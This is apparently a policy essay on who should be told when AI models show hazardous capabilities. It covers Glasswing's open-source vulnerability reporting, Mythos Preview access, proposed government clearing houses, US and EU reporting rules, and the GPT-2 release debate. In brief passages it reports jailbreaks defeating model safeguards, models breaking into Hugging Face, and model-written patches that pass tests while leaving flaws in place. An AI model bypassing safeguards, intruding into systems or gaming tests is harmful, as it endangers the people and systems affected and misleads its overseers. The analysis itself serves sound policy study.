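An obvious objection to telling the exposed parties is that a warning doesn't help people who are too busy to act on it. Anthropic publishes running totals for its open-source reports, and its figures for May and November give some idea of how maintainers have coped.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
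| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects receiving reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws with a patch | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6% to 12%, as maintainers fixed flaws faster than before. But the number still waiting for a patch roughly tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460, because Anthropic was sending reports faster than maintainers were fixing the flaws.

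*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports a much lower figure, from a count by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. Garrity went through the ledger, Anthropic's public list of findings it has reported or plans to report. Excluding duplicates and entries Anthropic had withdrawn, the ledger listed 5,276 flaws. Of these, 217 were marked as fixed, 4,866 more had gone to maintainers, and Anthropic had yet to send the other 193.

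Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked Garrity's numbers against Anthropic's dashboard and found that both sets were accurate but measured different things. The 217 are ledger entries marked "fixed". The 629 include every reported flaw for which a maintainer has since released a fix, even if the maintainer never replied to Anthropic. The larger figure is the better measure of repairs. Neither covers what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco found and fixed in their own products, so the public record leaves out the part of Glasswing that probably worked best. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ends its post by advertising its products.

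VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) makes two further points that are weaker than they look. Garrity takes the rise in the ledger's duplicates, from 2 to more than 1,600 in two months, as a sign that other people are finding and fixing the same flaws first. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own. The duplicates are still bad for maintainers, who had already received many of them as reports, and Anthropic had to lower its November totals when it noticed. Garrity also traced 442 public CVE entries to Anthropic, found that attackers had exploited only two, and treats this as evidence that the danger was exaggerated. But one would also expect a low number if the warnings were reaching maintainers in time.

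The complaint about workload is harder to answer. Several maintainers told Anthropic in the spring that they were short of time, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. The workload at curl, a data-transfer program that many other products include, is one example. In May its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, described spending hours on five flaws that Anthropic had presented as confirmed. Only one turned out to be a vulnerability, and its severity was low. By November Stenberg had received 45 reports through Glasswing. Of the 34 that were public, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were of low severity and nine still awaited assessment.

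curl no longer accepts private reports of low- or medium-severity flaws. Since 26 October anyone who finds one has to post it publicly, because of what the project calls an "avalanche" of reports from all sources, as Cornelißen recounts. An overloaded defender may therefore stop offering a private channel, which is the thing that makes it possible to warn defenders before attackers.

Anthropic's main safeguard against bad reports was human review, and it could not review fast enough. Six outside security companies reproduce the models' findings, judge how serious they are and write up those that prove real. By November they had examined 6,376 findings and confirmed 94% of them. The confirmed findings include duplicates and real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, so the rate does not measure how many were useful to maintainers. It also excludes findings that went straight to maintainers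 without this review. These had become the majority of reports, accounting for 3,225 of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported, by its count.

Some maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings, and in October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, which offers free, regular scans to open-source projects that sign up (*Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026). Because maintainers choose to join, the service is fairer than sending thousands of reports to people who never wanted them. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*, notes that the reports come without human review, so maintainers have to separate real flaws from false alarms themselves. The service therefore suits a project with staff to spare better than one with a single volunteer.

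Anthropic's broader reply is that its policy is to include a suggested fix where it can, and to agree on a sustainable pace before sending many findings to one project. In November, as part of its case for shortening its deadlines, it also argued that models can now help write the repairs. There is some evidence against relying on models for this. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious, complex flaws under varying conditions. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way of exploiting the flaw and did not wrongly change how the program behaved. Both models had low success rates. They often fixed only some of the vulnerable code, or added a check that passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place.

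Six deliberately difficult flaws are a small sample, and the two developers have since released stronger models. But the result suggests that a maintainer who receives a report with a machine-written patch still has to read the patch carefully, so the patch may save less time than it seems to.

Deadlines add to the pressure. By November, many high- and critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported more than 90 days earlier were past their publication date but still not public. Anthropic is giving their maintainers another 30 days and will start publishing the reports on 1 January 2027. Flaws in software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, can get a longer timetable by agreement, and the new limits do not apply to unreviewed findings. In other cases, if a project is slow to fix a flaw, its users will learn about it at the same time as attackers.

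### Who chooses the defenders

In an essay for Aspen Digital, four employees of Comcast, the US cable and internet company, object to Anthropic deciding by itself who would get Mythos Preview. They compare this to the early years of software security, when the people who found flaws and the vendors had no agreed rules, and users suffered as a result. The remedy then was a set of public standards, and they propose the same for early access to powerful models, which they call "Responsible Advanced Access".

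Their most persuasive point is that a developer choosing recipients privately will probably miss whole sectors, because power grids, telephone networks and factories run on very different software, and no single company can see all of it. They also worry that if one bank can search its systems with the best available model and its rival can't, customers will have a reason to switch, and the rival may never learn why the developer passed it over. They add that if developers release such models faster than defenders can absorb them, catching up gets harder for everyone.

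They would keep the technical details private but publish rules stating who is eligible, what participants must do in return, in what order they get access, who coordinates the process and what happens to anyone who misuses the model. They think existing US advisory bodies could do the coordinating without a new licensing system. Comcast has an interest here, as a large network operator that was not among the partners Anthropic named at the launch. That interest doesn't make the argument wrong, and the same complaint would apply to any developer.

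One answer is that public rules take time to negotiate, and defenders had little time. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), writing for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, say the restricted release was meant to give defenders a head start before attackers had access to similar models. That head start lasted about five months. By September the Chinese company Zhipu AI had released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that can also build complete cyberattacks without human help. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. If a committee had spent those five months agreeing on who was eligible, defenders would have had no head start.

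The need for speed explains choosing partners privately in April better than it explains doing so in October, and Anthropic's process has become somewhat more open. In June it extended access to power, water and telecommunications companies and to healthcare providers. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* quotes its criterion, that a successful attack on a partner's code "could be catastrophic". Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. In October it began a programme with 11 firms to protect industrial control systems, and it now lets security professionals apply for one of three levels of access to its models, though it still decides whom to accept. At the launch, Anthropic had suggested that an independent body might eventually be better suited to run this work.

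Choosing partners by how much damage an attack on them could do favours large organisations. A small hospital is unlikely to qualify, but may depend on software from a company that does. When the OpenBSD maintainers fixed their 27-year-old flaw, everyone who installed the update benefited, including people who had never heard of Glasswing. The screening update likewise protected people who had never heard of the Paraphrase Project. The selection of partners matters less when defenders share a product, because a patch also protects users who were not warned. It matters much more for organisations that wrote their own software or have equipment they cannot easily update. Those organisations received neither the model nor a patch during the head start. Since September, both they and anyone planning to attack them have been able to search their code with GLM-5.3.

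## The view that a government clearing house should be told

Warning those exposed to a harm is easiest if you know who they are and can get their attention. Microsoft met both conditions when it approached DNA synthesis companies. A graduate student who discovers that a model can redesign a virus may know nobody at such a company and have no laboratory to check whether the danger is real. The student could instead report to a government office, which would check the finding and pass it to whoever has to act.

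Governments also have information and powers that most defenders lack. They hold classified information about what hostile states and terrorists are trying to do. They can test other models for the same skill, require a developer to guard its model against theft, and warn their allies. Many already have agencies that protect the public from epidemics and cyberattacks, whatever the cause.

### Finders, a coordinator and defenders

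In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), O'Brien, Ee and colleagues drew up a plan for a government clearing house in the United States. They interviewed 66 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society, and based the plan loosely on coordinated vulnerability disclosure.

In their plan, a finder can be a developer testing its own model, an evaluator under contract, an independent researcher or a government tester. Finders report to a coordinator, which sorts the reports and sends the important ones to defenders. Defenders include government agencies, AI companies, firms that rent out computing power, and specialised businesses such as DNA synthesis companies.

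The plan groups defenders by type of risk and puts each group under an agency that knows the subject. CISA would lead on cyberattacks, the Department of Health and Human Services on biological weapons, and the National Nuclear Security Administration on nuclear ones. No agency is an obvious choice for models that can copy themselves or act without human control, so the coordinator would handle those itself. The coordinator would send a report to everyone in the relevant group at once, and would alert the President and the National Security Council to any capability that could kill hundreds of people.

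O'Brien and colleagues expect the office to receive 100 to 1,000 reports a year, mostly from the five to ten companies with the most advanced models, and estimate that 15 staff and $8 million a year could handle them. A report would identify the model and describe the tests, their results, the safeguards and the computing power used in training. It would leave out the model's design, training data and training methods, which a spy or a competitor would want to steal.

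Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee (2024), in *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, argue that the reports should concern capabilities, because a capability report can arrive while there is still time to prevent the harm. Most proposals for AI reporting cover incidents, which are reported only after something has gone wrong.

O'Brien and colleagues identified four gaps in the arrangements that existed in 2024:

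- **Evaluation.** Developers and governments had no reliable set of tests and had not agreed which capabilities were dangerous. Some tests designed for one company's model did not transfer easily to another's.
- **Reporting.** Companies feared leaks and bad publicity. Finders also risked breaking the law, for instance if a model worked out classified nuclear information, or if the only way to confirm a finding was to make an illegal substance. Employees who reported a danger had no whistleblower protection.
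- **Coordination.** No US agency had the task, or the money, to collect capability reports and share them.
- **Defence.** Some risks, such as deception by AI models, had no clear owner in government.

The plan addresses the last three gaps but largely takes the first as given. This is a serious limitation because a coordinator can't sort reports well without some agreement on what counts as dangerous. Many of the experts interviewed thought the existing definitions were too vague. Companies might then report trivial findings to avoid liability, or withhold important ones because they were unsure of legal protection. Several experts also warned that a system built to notice sudden leaps could miss a danger that grows in small steps, and they wanted continuous monitoring eventually.

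Early warning gives defenders extra time only if hostile actors do not know that the capability exists or cannot get a system that has it. Neither is true if a developer has already published an open-weight model and everyone knows what it can do. The coordinator could still tell defenders what to prepare for, but they would have no head start.

### The cyber scenario and Mythos Preview

O'Brien and colleagues illustrate the plan with two invented scenarios. In the first, a leading developer tests a model partway through training and discovers a leap in its ability to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. Almost two years after the paper was published, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model with a similar ability, to selected partners. The table compares the scenario with that release.

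| Step | Scenario, written in 2024 | Mythos Preview, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The developer finds the ability partway through training | Anthropic finds the ability in a model it had not trained on security tasks |
| First report | The developer tells the coordinator, which informs CISA | Anthropic works directly with US national security agencies |
| Government response | CISA confirms the result and alerts the National Security Council | The Treasury Secretary leads, largely because of the threat to the financial system |
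| Restriction | The developer improves its security and limits deployment | Anthropic keeps the model from the public |
| Search for flaws | Federal agencies and the developer search critical infrastructure together | Partner companies search their own products, and Anthropic searches open-source code |
| Head start | An adversary has a similar model a year later | An open-weight model can build complete attacks after about five months |
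| Result | The adversary's attack has minimal effect | By November, one in eight of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported has a patch |

The scenario got a lot right, including using the dangerous skill to repair the systems it threatens. Anthropic managed the early steps without a coordinator. According to Herrera and Nolan, it consulted US security agencies when it extended access beyond the first partners. But Anthropic was about to be valued at $965 billion, and a company of that size can get an agency's attention, so the graduate student would need the coordinator much more.

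Anthropic also gave up secrecy early by announcing on 7 April what the model could do. From then on, the head start depended entirely on attackers being unable to get a similar model. A confidential report to a coordinator might have preserved both conditions for a while. But Anthropic needed dozens of organisations to start searching their code, and recruiting them without the news getting out would have been hard.

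In the scenario, O'Brien and colleagues are most optimistic about repairs, assuming that defenders can find and fix the major flaws within a year. A government office could have helped decide which flaws mattered most, but it would not have given volunteer maintainers more time to fix them.

### The biological scenario

The second scenario concerns an AI tool for designing biological molecules. Users can train it further on pathogen data so that it proposes new viruses, and with each version more of its designs look likely to work. It can also design proteins that do the same harm as known ones but look different to DNA screening software. Academic researchers discover this while testing the latest version before its release. Experts expect that many others could build a similar tool within six to twelve months, and that someone might publish it.

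The researchers tell the company. If the law requires the company to report, the company informs the coordinator. If no law requires this and the company does nothing, the researchers can report to the coordinator themselves through a whistleblowing channel. The coordinator passes the finding to the biological working group, whose lead agency tests it in a Defense Department laboratory. The agencies then ask the developer to restrict the tool to people who have an institutional affiliation and a good reason to use it. DNA companies develop screening that checks what a sequence does as well as what it resembles. The government may also require each design to carry a signed digital certificate stating what the user asked for, which a DNA company could check before filling an order. Other agencies explore using the tool to design vaccines.

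The plan's summary calls the tool open-source, but the scenario depends on the developer still controlling it. If anyone could download the tool, restricting access would be useless and a user could remove the software that issues certificates, though better DNA screening would still help.

Microsoft's Paraphrase Project handled a real case of the screening problem without a coordinator. The scenario mainly adds an early laboratory test. The DNA companies could reasonably install a cheap update without that test, but for a more expensive measure, such as stockpiling a treatment, a government laboratory could give defenders the evidence they need before they commit.

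### What developers must report now

The United States briefly had a rule that covered capabilities. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required developers of the most powerful models to report certain safety test results to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls within the Commerce Department. The order relied on a section of the Defense Production Act that the government had previously used only for limited surveys of the defence industry. Kraprayoon and colleagues warned that a court or the next administration might overturn the rule. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*).

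Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It calls for an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with a narrower job than the office O'Brien and colleagues want. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA were to form it within 30 days, with companies taking part voluntarily. It would coordinate searches for software vulnerabilities, confirm any that were found and help distribute patches. It could therefore handle the flaws that Mythos Preview found, but it was not set up to handle the discovery that a model could find them.

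A separate section of the order deals with capabilities. Agencies must create a classified test of how good models are at hacking, and the director of the NSA decides which ones are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and the two can choose those partners together. The order also tells CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Anthropic's selection of partners was likely to miss small organisations like these.

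This is the closest current US equivalent of the proposed early warning system, but it covers only hacking and depends on developers coming forward. The published order gives independent researchers no way to report a capability. It also rules out mandatory licensing. Just Security, a US law and policy site, argues that the President could not lawfully have imposed licensing through this order without authority from an existing or new law.

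Some critics say that licensing has arrived anyway. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) points to the withdrawal of Fable 5 and to OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which went to only a small group of US companies at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". The two organisations could be wrong about the framework's details, since few people have seen them. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finalised it in August without releasing it. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) says it was still unclear in October which models the framework covered. A clearing house whose rules are secret isn't much use to a finder deciding whom to tell.

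US federal law imposes no general duty to report a hazardous AI finding. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that US developers need not publicly disclose alarming new capabilities that have not yet caused concrete harm. A public company must report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, but it may have no duty to report a worrying test result.

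California goes further with its 2025 law on frontier AI, which places the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish how they assess catastrophic risks and what they find, or face fines of up to $1 million per violation. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or warn an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. A hazardous skill discovered in testing is not, by itself, such an incident, but it might appear in the published assessments or in the summaries of risks from internal use that large developers send to the same office, normally every three months. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours, also for safety incidents.

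The EU's AI Act comes closest to covering capabilities, though only indirectly. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks if it trains a model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, because the law presumes that such a model has "high-impact capabilities". The developer must then assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents without undue delay. Companies that have signed the accompanying code of practice also agree to send the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks before release, which should include any dangerous skill they already know about. But computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and a small biological design tool could fall well below the threshold.

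All these duties fall on developers, and none of them gives an outside researcher a dependable way to get a capability finding to a DNA company or a hospital.

### A fusion centre for classified threats

Part of the difficulty is that the government and developers each know things the other does not. Developers can see what their models can do and how people try to misuse them, while intelligence agencies know which groups are seeking weapons and where those groups are stuck. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026), by a former head of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center where the two could combine this information. It also lists similar ideas from other researchers, including a "federal fusion point for AI risk information" suggested by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

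The centre would take reports of dangerous capabilities and suspicious use, test models against classified information, and judge whether publishing a finding would help an attacker. It would also send information back to companies, which could use it to design better safeguards. Hersman would start with biology, because governments and companies already have ways to share information about cyberattacks but no established system for biological threats from AI.

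This would help with findings that nobody can assess from public information alone. A model might explain a step in making a weapon that its developer considers trivial, when an intelligence agency knows that several terrorist groups have failed at it. O'Brien and colleagues' coordinator could pass such a finding to the right agency, but the fusion centre would have people from both sides in one secure building.

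Secrecy limits who can take part. Hersman expects the people with security clearances to be a small group of US citizens, though many AI researchers come from other countries. A DNA company would probably receive only a summary with the classified parts removed, and might have to pay for new screening without knowing why. Hersman accepts that companies will need such summaries and that the government should lower the classification of material as it ages. The centre therefore looks better suited to judging how serious a threat is than to warning everyone who must respond to it.

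### What a report can bring

A company that tells the government its model is dangerous may lose the right to sell it. Opponents of reporting could cite June 2026, when the Commerce Department's restrictions forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, although it was Amazon, not Anthropic, that had reported the problem.

Anthropic had also been giving the government information for months. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified officials several times of Fable 5's planned release and that they had not objected. Anthropic had given them a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, that would get access to Mythos. The administration approved the list, but Anthropic later said it had added about 50 more. According to press reports cited by Herrera and Nolan, one of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected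 of links to China. A source close to Anthropic says the company cut off a global telecommunications firm soon after the government asked. The longer list still damaged trust, and the NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

The government was already suspicious when Amazon told it about the finding. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described the jailbreak to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 11 June and added that the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models were a concern. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. On 12 June the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to act. A formal letter followed that afternoon, but Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described their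 evidence only verbally.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies a 2018 export control law as the most likely legal basis for the directive. The law lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence, and the department has often done so for sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Using the law to bar every foreign national in the world from a product was unprecedented. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research organisation LawAI, told Fortune that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

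Anthropic's openness did not protect it, and part of what it disclosed counted against it. Other developers could reasonably conclude that they should tell the government less. Yet the episode also shows why a competent coordinator would be useful. The dispute was about whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done, and Anthropic later found that several could. O'Brien and colleagues recommend testing comparable models as one of the first responses. A coordinator could have run that test before the government decided to remove a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

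Supporters of a clearing house want legal protection for those who report. O'Brien and colleagues would exempt trade secrets from freedom of information requests and protect companies from liability for sharing test results. Hersman wants firewalls to stop regulators and police from using the fusion centre's information to punish companies. These protections would make reporting safer, but they can't reasonably include a guarantee that a report will never lead to a restriction. If a model could help someone start an epidemic, the government would have to act on what it had learned. Anthropic itself supports a government power to block unsafe releases, provided the law sets out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

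The choice of office matters too. Kraprayoon and colleagues preferred the Bureau of Industry and Security, partly because it understood AI hardware from its work on export controls. After June 2026, companies may see that experience as a threat. O'Brien and colleagues also considered the US AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation), which is not a regulator and might worry companies less. But it is also part of the Commerce Department, so its reports could reach the Secretary who signed the letter to Anthropic.

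### An agency that wants to keep the finding

Some agencies also want to use what they are told. The NSA protects American computer systems and breaks into foreign ones, so it has reasons both to get a flaw in widely used software fixed and to exploit it. The US government settles such conflicts through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose public charter dates from November 2017.

An agency that learns of a new, unpublished flaw submits it to a secretariat run by the NSA and recommends either disclosing it or keeping it secret. Other agencies with an interest have five business days to agree or object. If they cannot agree, a board representing intelligence, law enforcement, defence and civilian departments decides. It considers how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much harm they could do with it, and how valuable the flaw is for intelligence.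 If the decision is to disclose, the government aims to tell the vendor within seven business days. The board reconsiders each flaw kept secret every year.

Keeping a flaw secret can cause serious harm. For years the NSA used a flaw in Microsoft Windows, and it told Microsoft only after someone had stolen the NSA's tool for exploiting it. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. Two months later the WannaCry attack used the stolen tool against computers that had not installed the patch, and disrupted hospitals across Britain.

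An agency may be similarly tempted if it learns that a model can break into a certain kind of industrial equipment, because it could use the model before the equipment's owners improve their defences. The charter covers flaws in information systems, so it would not oblige the agency to consult anyone about a capability. Executive Order 14409 also puts the NSA in charge of deciding which models are covered, and participating developers give the government early access to them. The NSA's expertise makes it a sensible choice, but this puts one of the agencies most likely to want a hacking capability among the first to get access.

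Under O'Brien and colleagues' plan, the coordinator would send each report to a working group, which could include private companies. This is a partial safeguard, because an agency would find it harder to suppress a finding that a dozen other organisations had already received. Kraprayoon and colleagues also suggest written agreements that limit what agencies may do with information from companies. Hersman would keep the fusion centre out of foreign intelligence collection, though it would still depend on the NSA and the CIA for much of its expertise. Outsiders would have trouble checking whether any of these limits worked, since both the reports and their use would be secret.

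### One government, many countries

Even an honest and efficient US office would answer to the US government, while people in other countries face many of the same dangers. Google's researchers engaged with the US government before publishing their code-breaking estimates, but the owners of the cryptocurrencies at risk live all over the world.

Access to Mythos was uneven in the same way. Its release alarmed foreign governments and businesses, which wanted to use it to secure their own software, but Anthropic's list of candidates, many of them overseas, went to the US government for approval. The June restrictions then applied to allies and adversaries alike, and even to foreign nationals working at Anthropic. Defenders in the United States also lost access to Mythos 5 in the resulting shutdown.

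O'Brien and colleagues focus on the United States because most developers of advanced models are there. They suggest sharing findings with close intelligence partners, with individual countries, or through existing groups that control the spread of weapons, but leave the design of reporting systems in China and Britain to later research. Hersman thinks a joint international centre would take too long to negotiate and prefers a network of national bodies, starting with the existing link between the American and British AI institutes. Export controls could make even that difficult, because the law may treat a detailed account of a dangerous capability as a controlled export. Conner adds that nobody outside the process knows whether the unpublished US framework lets developers share their models with other governments.

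A network of allies would still leave out some important developers. Zhipu AI had no duty to warn Washington before it released GLM-5.3, and a Chinese company that found a dangerous capability would probably not report it to an office linked to American intelligence. A hospital in Kenya or Brazil would depend on an allied government deciding to pass the warning on.

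## The view that everyone should be told at once

A public announcement reaches people whom no developer or agency would have thought to contact, and for some findings those people are the ones who have to act. Staff at a hospital in Kenya can read the warning in a newspaper instead of waiting for an allied government to pass it on.

The argument is strongest when no one can remove the danger at its source. The finder then has no obvious first recipient, and a private list mostly reflects whom the finder knows or considers important. Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* made this complaint about Project Glasswing in April 2026, arguing that 50 companies cannot replace the expertise of the whole research community, particularly on medical devices, regional banking software and other specialised systems.

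In July, two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts a huge public collection of AI models, as Sherman (2026) recounts in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*. Hugging Face was not on the list of about 150 organisations covered by Anthropic's programme. According to the think tank ORF Middle East, it counted as neither a cyber defender nor an operator of critical infrastructure.

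Secrecy also achieves little if attackers can make the discovery themselves, because a private warning then leaves only the public uninformed. Some defences consist entirely of ordinary people changing their habits, such as doubting a well-written email or moving their cryptocurrency to a safer address, and they won't know to do this during an embargo.

### GPT-2 and the replies to it

AI researchers took up this argument in February 2019, when OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on eight million web pages to predict the next word. It could write plausible paragraphs on many subjects, and OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonations and spam in bulk. OpenAI published a technical paper, a much smaller version of the model and the code for generating text, but withheld the full model, the training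 code and the dataset. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) calls this an "experiment in responsible disclosure".

In software security, responsible disclosure means warning the vendor first, but GPT-2 had no bug, and OpenAI was itself the vendor. OpenAI thought readers would need to become more sceptical of what they found online, and it told them so on the first day. It held back only the means of doing harm. In May it switched to "staged release", publishing larger versions in steps while partner institutions studied the full model. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) gives the sizes as 8% of the full model, then about a quarter, then half. The complete model followed in November.

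The day after OpenAI announced GPT-2, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) set out the case for releasing the model. Howard estimated that another group could train such a model for $50,000 to $100,000, which a government running a disinformation campaign could easily afford but a small organisation trying to expose the campaign could not. Howard argued that the only practical defence was to use the same tools, and expected them to work better in the hands of everyone affected. But Howard disliked the idea of releasing a dangerous model with no warning, and thought that a couple of months' delay would give people time to prepare. Howard wrote "Frankly, I don't know" about whether OpenAI should release the model.

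Other model builders were more confident in this view. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, to study how to detect it. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* reports that the best existing detectors could tell machine-written news from human-written news with 73% accuracy, while Grover reached 92% on its own articles. If the generator is also the best detector, withholding it deprives defenders of that detector.

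Rowan Zellers gave two more reasons for release in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*. The model was not yet good enough to do much damage, and a serious adversary could train a bigger one, since the largest Grover had cost only $35,000. Even so, the team at first gave the largest version only to researchers who applied for it. Zellers was uneasy about this because the team had written the rules for vetting applicants by itself.

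Salesforce released its own model, CTRL, in full that September. Salesforce's *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation* draws a comparison with information security, where researchers need access to dangerous tools to guard against them. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, add that scientists' self-imposed moratoriums have a poor record. As precautions, they had experts at the Partnership on AI, which brings together companies and civil society groups, review the release beforehand, and they included a code of conduct that they admitted had no legal force.

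Salesforce's chief scientist, Richard Socher, criticised OpenAI, arguing that such models were not dangerous. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, note that Socher later accepted the danger and treated it as a reason for openness.

The most direct reply came in August from Gokaslan and Cohen, two master's students at Brown University who had never worked on language models. *OpenGPT-2* describes how they and their colleagues reproduced the full GPT-2 with about $50,000 of computing and published the result, partly to show how easy it was. But they had adapted Grover's published code and kept most of its settings, so their work shows only that replication is easy once somebody has released the code for a similar model. By then OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and knew of no public release at full size. Capable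 teams had kept the model private for six months, until one of them saw no reason to and released it.

The fears about GPT-2 now look exaggerated. When OpenAI released the full model, it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it admitted it could not know of every threat. In April 2026, The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* concluded that the feared harms never materialised. According to Willison's *GPT-2 five years later* (2024), anyone could by then train an equivalent model for around $20.

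Zellers was therefore right that these models were not yet very dangerous. But releasing them produced a weaker defence than hoped. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, while OpenAI had estimated that a working system would need at least 99.9% accuracy. Since GPT-2 did little harm before or after its release, the episode can't settle what to do with a dangerous model.

### Attacks published without warning

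Researchers had already been publishing attacks on learning algorithms for years without telling anyone first. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) calls this "zero notification". A researcher who finds a way to fool a type of classifier posts a paper without warning the companies that use such classifiers. Some security researchers treat software flaws the same way, but most of their colleagues disapprove. Spring and colleagues expect the two fields' customs to conflict as soon as such a paper affects a widely used product.

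Researchers who publish without notifying anyone first do so partly out of habit, but often there is also nobody to notify. A standards body maintains the specification of MD5, an older cryptographic algorithm, and could receive a report about it, but nobody has that role for gradient descent. Companies also seldom reveal which algorithms their products use, so it is hard to know which of them to notify.

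On 19 March 2020 CERT/CC tried to bring this kind of finding into the ordinary system by publishing vulnerability note VU#425163, which covers classifiers trained by gradient descent. According to the note, an attacker can find a small change to an input that makes a trained network give it a quite different label. Finding such a change takes between seconds and weeks on ordinary computers, depending on the system. In one of the note's examples, specially made spectacle frames cause a facial recognition system to identify the wearer as somebody else. In another, stickers on a closed road made a Tesla on autopilot change lanes.

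CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution. It told readers to train their models on altered inputs of this kind and test them against known attacks, and it named three free software libraries for this. It also told them to protect the surrounding system, as they would with any other software, so that a fooled classifier does less damage. It warned that two popular alternatives, filtering inputs and hiding the information attackers use to construct altered ones, fail once an attacker knows about these defenses.

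The note's section for affected vendors is empty. CERT/CC explains that the information is generic, "so no vendors have been notified or listed here". The severity fields are also blank, giving a score of 0. When Spring and colleagues, some of whom had written the note, tried to fill them in, they got the maximum score of 10, because the weakness could crash a car. They suspected that the scoring system was at fault.

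The note shows what public disclosure can do when private disclosure is impossible. Anyone building a classifier could follow the advice, including companies CERT/CC had never heard of. But a hospital may not know that a scanner it buys contains a classifier, and so may not realise that the warning applies. Researchers had been publishing attacks on learning algorithms since 2004, but Spring and colleagues write that the information was not getting where it needed to go. As a thought experiment, they considered what would happen if such flaws received CVE identifiers, which might at least start a conversation between researchers and the people who run the systems. When they discussed the idea with CERT/CC's analysts, several people thought it might be better to treat such flaws as a general category of weakness. After a finding is published, somebody still has to bring it to the attention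 of the people who need it and explain it in terms they understand.

### What there is to publish

People who say everyone should be told often mean different things. Shevlane and Dafoe, who ask whether a given disclosure helps attackers or defenders more, note that researchers can release basic results, detailed results, code, data and trained models separately. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a four-level ladder to separate openness about evidence from openness about capabilities. Someone who finds a hazardous capability can publish the fact that it exists, how strong it is, the method, the code, or the model's weights (its trained parameters), and the case for openness is different for each.

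Publishing the bare fact that a capability exists is the easiest disclosure to defend. It lets people prepare, and often it's all they need. For example, people can start doubting anonymous reviews without having a text generator themselves. An announcement may still encourage rivals to try, since, as Howard observes, the hard part of developing a technology is often showing that it can be done at all. If no defence exists, a finder might reasonably say nothing. But a company that wants dozens of organisations to search their own code, as Anthropic did in April 2026, is unlikely to be able to keep the reason secret for long.

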